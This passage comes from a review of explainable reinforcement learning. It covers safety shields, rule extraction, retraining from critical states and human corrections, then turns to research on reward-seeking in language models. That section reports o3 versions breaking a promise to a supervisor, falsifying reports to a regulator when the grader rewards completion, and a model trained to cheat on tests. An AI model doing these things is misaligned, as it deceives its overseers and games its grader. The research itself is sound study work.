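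Their method starts from a model of the world that gives the probability of each outcome of each action, together with a rule such as "never collide". It calculates the risk of an action as follows:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum covers every state s′ that could come next. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the chance of breaking the rule in the remaining h − 1 steps if the agent takes only the safest actions from then on. An action's risk is therefore the chance of breaking the rule that remains even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

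The method then sorts states into four categories. In the delivery robot example, the rule is "never fall" and the threshold is 3.3%.

| Category | Definition | Delivery robot | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | A fork where the ramp carries a 2% risk | Either route |
| Critical | Some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it | A fork where the ramp carries a 5% risk | The long route |
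| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the threshold, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Halfway up an icy ramp, where going on carries a 6% risk and reversing 4% | Reversing, the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The rule is already broken | The robot has fallen | Nothing |

At the usual forks, this shield would make a robot with a fall penalty of 20 choose the same routes as one with a penalty of 60, without retraining. But someone has to choose the threshold, and it can be wrong, just as the penalty was.

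Rieder and colleagues explain the shield with three levels of trees. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed.

- Level 1 explains the category of the state. The distance to the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres, so the state is critical.
- Level 2 explains which actions the shield allows. The distance is less than 5 metres, so the vehicle has to brake. If it were greater, keeping the same speed would also be safe.
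- Level 3 shows what would happen after the blocked action. The vehicle would move to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

When outcomes are uncertain, the third level shows the most likely routes to an accident. In a game on a frozen lake where each move has a 5% chance of slipping, the shield blocked a move north. The tree showed enough paths into a hole to add up to a probability of 8%, above the threshold of 7.5%.

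The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. Rieder and colleagues measured how easy the trees are to understand by counting their nodes. The results below are for simulated motorway driving and for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. The second-level figures are averages, because the method builds a separate tree for each group of states.

| Task | Entries in lookup table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree |
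|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiway, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiway, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest case, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting it into levels leaves a person about five times less to read. In three of the six cases, the first two levels together are slightly larger than the single tree. The levels are most useful where the single tree is too big to read. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand any of the trees, but would like to.

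The trees are also small, partly because people can supply useful quantities for the questions in them, such as the distance to the nearest hole. With only raw coordinates, a tree might need separate questions for each hole's position.

The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. If the model gives the ramp a 2% risk when spilled oil has raised it to 12%, the shield will let the robot use the ramp, and the explanation will present it as safe. VIPER's *Pong* and cart-pole proofs also relied on known equations, but a company putting a robot in a crowded building may not have a model that good. The trees also don't explain the agent's own choices, such as why the robot took one route when the shield allowed both.

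### Rules extracted from a trained agent

A tree that compares one number at a time can be a clumsy way to express a simple idea. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) converts networks into rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program checks the rules in order and takes the action given by the first one whose conditions are met. The rules can refer to objects and directions, such as a door or the way to a key, instead of exact coordinates.

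This made a large difference when the size of the grid changed. In a task where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, Garrido-Merchán extracted nine rules from an agent trained on an 8-by-8 grid. The same rules averaged returns of 0.947 on a 6-by-6 grid and 0.988 on a 16-by-16 grid. Decision trees that used coordinates matched the rules on the original grid but scored zero on the others.

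A second game with a key and a door has only 16,944 reachable states, so Garrido-Merchán could calculate the exact return of every policy. If the program and the network disagree in some states, the return lost by using the program is:

loss = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) A(s)

The sum covers only the states where the network and the program disagree. d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s, with later visits counted for less, and A(s) is how much better the network's action would be than the program's if the program made all the later decisions. A disagreement adds little to the sum if the two actions are almost equally good or the network rarely visits the state.

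An older guarantee uses only the rate of disagreement and assumes that every disagreement reduces the return as much as possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disagreement rate of 5% gives a maximum loss of about 990 in a game where the best possible return is 0.81, so the guarantee is true but useless. The exact calculation for fully trained networks gave an average difference of 0.07 in the program's favour.

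Garrido-Merchán also had a computer edit the rules, keeping an edit only if the exact return rose. The programs extracted from fully trained networks had six rules and were already optimal. Those from networks whose training was stopped early were often poor, but after at most two edits each, 14 of the 15 were optimal and the other was very close. The repaired programs agreed with their networks only about 71% of the time, so they are inaccurate explanations of those networks, like the policy graphs that outperformed their agents.

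The method did worse where the state is a list of physical measurements, with no objects for the rules to refer to. On cart-pole, its rules scored below VIPER's trees in all 15 comparisons. Garrido-Merchán proves that some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable. If a network decides using a weighted sum of several measurements, the boundary between its actions is diagonal, and rules that test one measurement at a time can only approximate it with a staircase. If each of d measurements is divided into B intervals, the number of steps grows in proportion to B^(d − 1). With ten intervals, that is roughly 10 steps for two measurements, 1,000 for four and 10 million for eight.

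Rules can also describe an agent without replacing it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from recordings of an agent's behaviour and measure how often the rules for each action match what the agent does. They also measure how far the rules change during training, which can reveal that an agent has switched strategy even when its return stays the same. Such rules could help a developer decide which of the agent's skills to examine, but a proof about the rules would not apply to the agent.

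### Whether readable policies perform worse

The proofs do not require anyone to read the policy, and a computer can check some trees that are far too big for people to follow. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes. It kept 96% of the network's performance, scoring 4,014 compared with 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the conditions that led such a tree to an action, but a person cannot work through the tree unaided. *SPOT* (2025) therefore favours trees with a fixed size limit, but acknowledges that the best tree within the limit is notoriously hard to find.

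Vouros argued that designers should not assume a policy loses performance when it has to be small enough to read, and the most extensive comparison partly supports this. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert networks. The policies were decision trees, linear formulas, trees that test weighted sums, and very small neural networks. To compare them fairly, they rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that performs every calculation in sequence. They then measured how long the program took to choose an action, to approximate the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes, to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy.

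On a simulated moon landing, policies could become considerably simpler without losing reward. In *Pong*, the simpler policies did better, perhaps because a small policy cannot memorise accidental details. A tree offered the best balance in *Pong*, while a small neural network did so in the moon landing. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, where 180 numbers describe the state, none of the policies reached the required score. The number of values in the state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

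These results are less favourable to readable policies than they first appear, partly because Kohler and colleagues counted *Pong* as solved at a score of 14 out of 21. VIPER's trees had reached 20 with 127 nodes but needed 769, about six times as many, for a perfect 21. The *Seaquest* result, however, does not prove that a readable policy is impossible for that game, because the researchers tried only a few hundred policies on Atari games, all learned by imitation, with trees limited to a nominal 128 nodes. Time and bytes also don't measure whether the quantities in a policy mean anything to the reader.

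That omission matters for *ReShap*, which reports some of the highest scores for surrogates of agents that play from images. It runs the trained agent for 1,000 episodes and uses a neural network to compress each group of frames into 16 numbers. It then fits a surrogate to the agent's recorded choices, using a decision tree, a linear formula or a logistic regression (which calculates a probability for each action). The method also calculates Shapley values but does not use them to fit the surrogate. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

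| Game | Training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| *Road Runner* | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| *Road Runner* | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Moon landing | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Moon landing | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
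| Moon landing | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The trees for the two Atari games do not establish that a policy can be made readable without lowering its score, because the published diagrams show trees cut down to three levels of questions, while the scores belong to the full trees. The trees also rely on the features from the human study whose meanings are unknown, and they need the neural network that produces those features in order to play. A proof about such a tree could guarantee that it turns left when feature 13 is low, but not that it turns left when a ghost is on the right.

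In the moon landing, the numbers do have meanings, such as speed and angle, and the trees lost between 18% and 54% of the return. For the DQN agent, the tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states and the logistic regression agreed in 73%, yet the regression scored more than four times as much. One likely cause is that the surrogates learned only from states the original agent visited. Kohler and colleagues found that this kind of imitation did worse than letting the student play, as VIPER does, on both simple control problems and simulated robots.

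*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports results more informatively. It removes parts of an extracted tree step by step and measures the reward after each cut. Such measurements for a *ReShap* tree would let a reader see what the three-level version scores and decide whether it is good enough to replace the full tree.

A more radical answer is to make only the higher-level decisions readable. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue that rules for individual movements quickly become too complicated to read. In their system, NEXUS, short rules choose between skills such as shooting an enemy and surfacing for oxygen, and a separate neural network carries out each skill. A language model uses the game's manual to help write the rules and a reward for each skill. They report that NEXUS agents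 are competitive with ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents. In *Kangaroo*, the NEXUS agents reliably learned to climb and collect fruit, while the ordinary agents concentrated on fighting.

NEXUS got its information about objects directly from the game, so its results do not show how well it would work with camera images. Its readable rules also cover only part of the policy. For a delivery robot built this way, a proof about the rules could establish that the robot never selects the "cross the ramp" skill when the ramp is wet, but whether it stays on a dry ramp would still depend on a neural network.

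## Retraining experiments that use explanations to improve an agent

Bastani and colleagues repaired their *Pong* tree by adding one node, but developers usually have to improve a large neural network by training it further. Several groups have used explanations to choose where to focus this extra training. Their experiments are the most direct tests of whether explanations can help refine a policy, although in nearly all of them an algorithm uses the explanation without anyone having to read it.

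### Finding critical states

Most of these experiments start by finding the agent's critical states, where its choices matter most to the return. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), find them by learning to predict how episodes end. Their method needs only recordings of an agent's states, actions and results. A neural network first converts each step into a list of numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then reduces each step to a single number, f, taking into account which steps and episodes resemble each other. The last part of the model predicts the result as a weighted sum over the T steps of the episode:

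predicted result = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The steps with the largest weights are the critical ones. The basic version uses the same weights for every episode, so step 40 is equally important in every game. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate most strongly with the critical ones.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find critical states by interfering with the agent. They train a second network, the mask, which at each step either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. Training minimises the change in the expected return, η:

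|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

A mask that never interfered would achieve this trivially, so the training also pushes it to interfere often. The steps it still leaves alone are critical. In *Pong*, the agent can move at random just after hitting the ball, but not when the ball is coming back. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.2% on average.

Like HIGHLIGHTS, StateMask would treat the delivery robot's ramp as critical and the fork as unimportant, because choosing a route at random at the fork would lower the average return only from 6 to 5.5. But if the penalty for a fall should have been 60, the robot makes its mistake at the fork.

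The survey by Cheng and colleagues names refinement as an aim of XRL. All three researchers who wrote it also worked on StateMask and its successor, RICE.

### Corrected actions and new starting points

Guo and colleagues used critical states to build a table of corrected actions:

1. Collect episodes that the agent lost, and find the five most critical consecutive steps in each.
2. Replay each episode ten times, taking random actions at those steps.
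3. Whenever a replay ends in a win, store the random actions and the states in which they occurred.
4. In new games, use the stored action if the current state almost exactly matches one in the table. Otherwise, follow the original policy.

Across 500 games, the table raised the agent's win rate by 2.75 percentage points in *Pong*, 2.91 in a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, and 1.21 in a game between a kicker and a goalkeeper. Tables built from three of the four other explanation methods tested made the *Pong* agent worse.

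Cheng and colleagues largely failed to reproduce these gains. When they tried the table method again on the runner and the kicker, EDGE's explanations did not improve the agent in either game. The largest improvement from any of four explanation methods was 0.75 points. The two teams share three members, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues let the agent learn its own corrections by resetting the game to the start of the critical steps and continuing training from there. Well-trained agents improved their winning rates by only 0.47 to 2.47 percentage points across six games. Weaker agents gained much more, as the table shows.

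| Game | Gain with StateMask | Gains with three other explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 13.6 | 5.4 to 12.0 |
| Kicker against goalkeeper | 10.3 | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| *Connect 4* | 37.6 | 24.8 to 36.2 |
| *Breakthrough* (a board game) | 69.0 | 65.8 to 68.8 |

StateMask did best in every game, but in *Breakthrough* all four methods produced almost the same improvement. Since these agents had not finished learning, ordinary training might have produced much of that improvement. Cheng and colleagues did not include an agent that trained for the same time from ordinary starting states, or one that restarted from random points, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the explanations and how much from more training.

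Restarting only from critical states can also cause overfitting, in which the agent learns to handle those states but not the whole task. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed this on a security task in which an agent tests a malware detector by trying to get altered files past it.

| Extra training | Where the test started | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary starting states | 33.8% |
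| From ordinary starting states | Ordinary starting states | 38.8% |
| From critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| From critical states only | Ordinary starting states | 36.2% |
| From a mixture of both | Ordinary starting states | 58.4% |
| From a mixture, with a reward for exploring | Ordinary starting states | 68.2% |

The agent that trained only from critical states did well when the test began in those states, but from ordinary starting states it did slightly worse than the agent that continued training without an explanation.

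### Mixing critical and ordinary starting states

RICE avoids this problem by drawing its starting states from a mixture:

μ(s) = β d̂(s) + (1 − β) ρ(s)

μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, d̂ is the distribution of critical states, ρ is the distribution of ordinary starting states, and β is the share of starts drawn from d̂. In practice, the old policy plays an episode, a mask picks the most critical state, and training resumes from that state. β values of 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best.

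RICE also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it doesn't simply repeat its old strategy. One network, f, has fixed random parameters, and another, f̂, learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor in states the agent has seldom visited, so the error can serve as a bonus:

reward used in training = r + λ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²

The number λ sets the size of the bonus, which shrinks as a state becomes familiar.

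Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robots and four applications: cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving and the malware detector. They compared it with ordinary further training using PPO, with restarts from critical states only, and with Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, in which an old policy guides the training of a new one. RICE had the highest average score on all eight tasks. They also ran RICE with starting points chosen at random from the states the old agent had visited. The last column of the table below shows how much of RICE's improvement this version achieved.

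| Task | Before | Further PPO training | RICE with random states | RICE | Share achieved with random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| Half-cheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 | 33% |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 | None (it got worse) |
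| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 21% |
| Malware detector | 42.2% | 49.3% | 48.6% | 57.5% | 42% |

This comparison isolates the choice of states, because the rest of the method stays the same. On the simulated robots, the explanation contributed very little. In the four applications, it accounted for more than half of the improvement, which is good evidence that the critical states helped training. A harder test would replace the mask with a simple rule, such as restarting a few steps before each failure. If the rule worked equally well, developers would not need an explanation method to choose the states.

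RICE uses a simplified mask that takes about 17% less time to train than the original. The mask is trained to maximise the masked agent's return plus a bonus for every random action. Cheng and colleagues justify this by assuming that, in every state, the agent's choice is on average at least as good as a random action. That assumption may fail for an agent that needs refining, because its worst decisions could be worse than random. The mask would then replace those decisions with random actions to raise the return, and label them unimportant. In the StateMask experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested a very similar design on weak agents and found it less faithful for this reason. In RICE's tests, however, the simplified mask was about as faithful as the original and led to similar scores after retraining.

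RICE also needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state, or an agent trained to get back to it. Training from a critical state may help little if the agent already makes the best choice there. The method also fails when the original agent is very poor. In a game where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the agent had barely left its starting point, so its critical states were meaningless and RICE worked no better than the exploration bonus alone.

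### What RICE's theory guarantees

Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the refined policy and the best possible one:

V*(ρ) − V′(ρ) ≤ constant × ε/(1 − γ)² × max d*(s)/d̂(s)

V* and V′ are the expected returns of the best policy and the refined one from ordinary starting states. ε limits how much the refined policy could still gain, on average, by changing a single action. The last factor is the highest ratio, across all states, of how often the best policy visits a state, d*(s), to how often the method selects that state as a starting point. The limit is therefore low when training starts often enough in all the states the best policy visits.

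Cheng and colleagues argue that critical states give a lower limit than random ones. Their argument assumes that a policy with a higher return always covers the best policy's states at least as well. They illustrate this assumption with a two-state example, but the delivery robot shows how it can fail. Suppose one robot uses the ramp on 1 trip in 100 and otherwise takes the long route, for a return of about 5. Another always uses the ramp but falls 20% of the time, for a return of 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. The first robot has the higher return, but the second visits the ramp, which the best policy would use, 100 times as often.

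Even if the assumption holds, a smaller upper limit on the gap doesn't guarantee a better agent. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the real gap could be far below the limit for both critical and random states. The experiments are stronger evidence for RICE than the theory is.

### Explaining an agent's mistakes at two levels

Critical states show where an agent's choices matter, but not why its return is too low. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, try to explain the shortfall at two levels. At the higher level, they use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward, to find a reward r̂ under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal. Comparing r̂ with the real reward r indicates what the agent has misjudged. At the lower level, they look for "misleading" actions, for which the agent had a better alternative:

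misleading level = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the delivery robot, taking the long route at the original fork would have a misleading level of 1.

The retraining uses both levels. It replaces the reward with r + θ(s, a)(r − r̂), where the algorithm adjusts the function θ to maximize the real reward that the resulting policy earns. It also limits how often the agent may repeat the most misleading actions.

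Liu and Zhu tested the method on four simulated robots that received rewards only once every 20 steps. They compared it with RICE and with a method that learns an additional reward without using explanations. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Robot | Before | Both levels | New reward only | Limit on actions only | RICE | Learned reward, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 383 | 716 | 696 | 422 | 456 | 548 |
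| Hopper | 193 | 318 | 289 | 210 | 233 | 247 |
| Walker | 135 | 243 | 211 | 176 | 177 | 205 |
| Ant | 68 | 106 | 88 | 75 | 77 | 78 |

Using both levels worked best on all four robots, but the method also beat RICE on each of them without an explanation. One likely reason is that a learned reward can guide the agent at every step, while RICE had to wait for the delayed reward. This large advantage has nothing to do with explaining the agent. Liu and Zhu also say that the limit on actions alone outperformed RICE, but in their published results it scored slightly lower on all four robots.

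Most of the improvement came from the new reward, r̂. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that people can read r̂ only in simple settings, such as a map of a drone's position, and they include the list of misleading actions because it remains readable in complicated settings. The list, which is the more readable part of the explanation, therefore contributed less to the agent's performance.

They also treat a rise in the score as evidence of fidelity, meaning that the explanation correctly identifies why the agent was not optimal. This reasoning is circular. A training signal can improve an agent even if it misdescribes the agent's mistakes, just as general advice to practise more could help a chess player whose weaknesses nobody has identified. Liu and Zhu ran additional tests in which they replaced the misleading actions with RICE's critical states or left out the comparison between the two rewards.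 These are better controls for measuring the explanation's usefulness, but they don't independently test whether it is true.

### Critical states chosen by a language model

Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the mask with a language model, GPT-4o. They convert recordings of the agent's play into text, describe the rules, and ask the model to pick the critical states and explain the choice. The model then suggests better actions for those states, rewards or penalises what the agent does there, or does both.

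With both, the average score in *Pong* rose from 0.3 to 0.8, while RICE left it at 0.3. On the simulated hopper, the score rose from 3,572 to 3,987, compared with 3,756 for RICE. The ranking was the same for the walker and the ant.

These comparisons test much more than the choice of critical states, because the language model also supplies knowledge of how to play. Tan and colleagues partly separated the two in *Pong* and on the hopper:

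| Source of critical states | Training signal | *Pong* | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask | Language model's rewards | 0.40 | 3,802 |
| Language model | Exploration bonus | 0.35 | 3,789 |
| Language model | Language model's rewards | 0.50 | 3,891 |

When both versions used the language model's rewards, the states chosen by the language model raised the hopper's score by 89 points more than those chosen by StateMask. The difference is modest, given standard deviations of about 70. The experiment did not test random states, which could have shown whether the rewards would help in almost any state.

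The language model's reasons are easy to read. In one *Pong* game, it wrote that the paddle was too far to the left to reach the ball. But the model received only a description of the play, along with instructions that specified when a point ends and which situations to treat as critical. It could judge that a move was bad without identifying what in the network had caused it, so its reasons served more as feedback on the play than as an explanation of the agent's policy.

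### Corrections from people

People can also do this coaching. Robots fail partly because developers cannot anticipate every situation during training, and experts usually make the repairs. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) explore whether non-experts could make them. After a failure, a person says which action the robot should have taken or which it should avoid. The system then uses the correction to restrict the robot's high-level decisions, much like a shield. *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures* (van Waveren, 2022) has the same purpose and combines non-experts' corrections with formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking that a system obeys its rules.

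The main drawback is how much human attention this takes. If a person needs five minutes to review each of the delivery robot's falls, find the mistake and suggest an alternative, a hundred corrections would take more than eight hours. With a 5% chance of falling on each trip over the ramp, the robot would need about 2,000 trips to produce a hundred falls, and falls would become rarer as it improved.

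Some tasks also make corrections hard to express. A supervisor can easily tell a robot to take the other route, but the simulated walker applies a separate force at each of six joints many times in every run. Few people could say which force was wrong and by how much. Developers can reduce the work by having people explain their feedback, so that one comment applies to many similar episodes. They can also let the agent's network label some of the steps, though its labels may repeat its mistakes.

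In return, people can supply information that the reward lacks. For example, a supervisor could forbid the ramp whenever the chance of a fall exceeds 3.3%, as the delivery robot's shield did. The system has to enforce this rule or change the reward. If it only adds a few corrected examples and resumes ordinary training, the robot will tend to return to the ramp because the reward is unchanged.

Corrections can also have unintended effects in other situations, as they did on other boards in Solomon and colleagues' experiment. Explanations might help people find the right step to correct and notice such effects. To measure any benefit, researchers would have to give explanations to only some of the people making corrections, then compare the time each group spent and the resulting agents.

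### Improvements that depended on people

For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 41 people, who watched videos with the critical steps highlighted and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Of these, 71% chose StateMask for a strong agent and 59% for a weaker one. The survey measured agreement with participants' expectations, since it did not ask them to predict the agent's behaviour or find a fault.

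In two cases, however, the researchers themselves drew a conclusion from an explanation and used it to improve an agent. Guo and colleagues examined a runner that kept losing to an opponent trained to confuse it by falling over. In lost games, the steps their explanation marked as critical coincided with the opponent's strange behaviour, so they suspected that seeing the opponent distracted the runner. When they hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points. Hiding the opponent at steps chosen by four other explanation methods raised the win rate by 8.5 to 25.4 points. The result supports their hypothesis, although they did not try hiding the opponent at random steps or throughout the game.

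The other case comes from the malware detector task. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the agent repeated one action several times for a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first repetition as important. Ordinary further training had also helped less than they expected. They inspected the reward and found that it compared each new state with the first state instead of the previous one. With the same flaw, the delivery robot would earn points at every step for its total distance from the start, so it could keep earning them by standing still.

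They corrected the comparison, tripled the near-zero intermediate rewards, and trained a new agent. Its success rate was 72.0%, compared with 42.2% under the old reward and 57.5% after RICE's automatic retraining. This is the clearest example in these experiments of an explanation helping people refine an agent, and changing the reward did not change how success was measured. But they made two corrections at once, and the explanation was only one of their clues. Engineers who inspected the reward without it might have found the same fault.

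Automatic retraining would not have fixed that fault, because it takes the reward as given. It can even make an agent worse under a more appropriate reward. Suppose retraining teaches the delivery robot to cross the ramp faster, so that the short route takes 2 steps instead of 3 but the chance of a fall rises from 5% to 8%. With a penalty of 20, the return rises from 6 to 10 − 2 − 1.6 = 6.4, so the experiment looks successful, but with the correct penalty of 60, the return falls from 4 to 10 − 2 − 4.8 = 3.2.

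## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most training of language models also takes the reward as given, usually from an automated grader. For general conversation, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a separate network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and coding, a program checks the answer or runs tests on the code, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Agents that use software tools can learn in the same way over many steps. The three aims of XRL still apply, because people need to predict what a model will do, decide whether that is acceptable and correct it if not. The usual explanations work less well. The model's state is the text so far, so there are often no pixels to highlight. Each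 action adds only a word or part of a word, so comparing Q-values for two words would reveal little about a plan that takes thousands of them.

### Whether a model follows its grader or its users

A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. The *CoinRun* agent posed the same problem until researchers moved the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the pursuit of whatever the grader rewards "reward-seeking" and looks for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which developed the model's capabilities and included no safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded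 even numbers. A late version of the model answered 4.

Such examples are suggestive, but prompts are an unreliable test for reward-seeking. The model may treat the prompt's claims about the grader as false, or detect that it is being tested and act as it predicts the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that presented the grader's preferences as established fact.

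Teaching a model one such fact would not be enough. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like the style too, or the documents may simply have brought the style to mind. The researchers dealt with this by setting the grader against another authority:

1. Choose two incompatible ways to write the same code, such as for-loops and list comprehensions (a compact alternative to a loop in the Python language).
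2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops

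If the two copies used comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model followed users' preferences more often than the grader's. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, between the grader and a fictional European regulation.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late versions of o3. The gaps changed much less when the documents put two other authorities in conflict. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive specifically to graders rather than to authorities in general.

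Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not complete its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke its promise.

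| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap suggests that the late version's honesty depended on the grader. A developer who knew only that the model kept its promise 91% of the time under an honest grader might think it was honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave similar results.

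The gap between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents also affected the models in other ways. Both sets of documents reduced how often the early version broke promises, probably because they all discussed honesty. Learning that the grader rewarded task completion barely changed the late version's rate.

The researchers checked the method on models whose preferences they had set themselves, much as Greydanus and colleagues checked saliency maps on agents they had taught to cheat. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. They also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader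 gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

This is good evidence about what a model is optimising, which very few XRL papers address. The researchers changed one thing the model had learned and observed the effect, so they did not have to rely on a plausible reading of its behaviour. But the method does not show how the network represents its grader, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. The trend may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a pseudonymous researcher's project for a training course, on a different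 model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that RLVR always makes models seek reward.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers would like to know why some training runs might produce reward-seeking while others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

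As a simplified example, suppose a model trains on 100 tasks, and each task multiplies the strength of every strategy that would succeed at it by 1.1. Reward-seeking would succeed at all of them. Each narrow habit, such as always checking a particular file, would succeed at only one type of task but starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking.

| Types of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking relative to each habit at the end |
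|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 | 5.3 |

Each row has the same total amount of training. With more variety, each habit receives less of that training but reward-seeking does not, so reward-seeking overtakes the habits despite starting weak. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, similarly finds in a more careful toy model that enough additional variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is initially less likely.

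This complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to vary the training tasks. Placing the coin at random in a few *CoinRun* levels helped because an agent that simply ran to the end of the level then sometimes missed it. Varied tasks don't penalise reward-seeking in the same way, since a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well on all of them. Højmark and colleagues make the same point, and add that punishing bad behaviour may only teach such a model what the grader punishes.

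Apollo Research tested the framework on several training pipelines and models, and hopes that developers can use it to find and change the pressures that produce unwanted traits, which would be a form of refinement. However, the prediction about variety concerns only one influence. Varied training might also strengthen other general strategies, including honestly trying to do what the user asked, and the simplified example cannot be used to predict which strategy would dominate.

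### Written reasoning as an explanation

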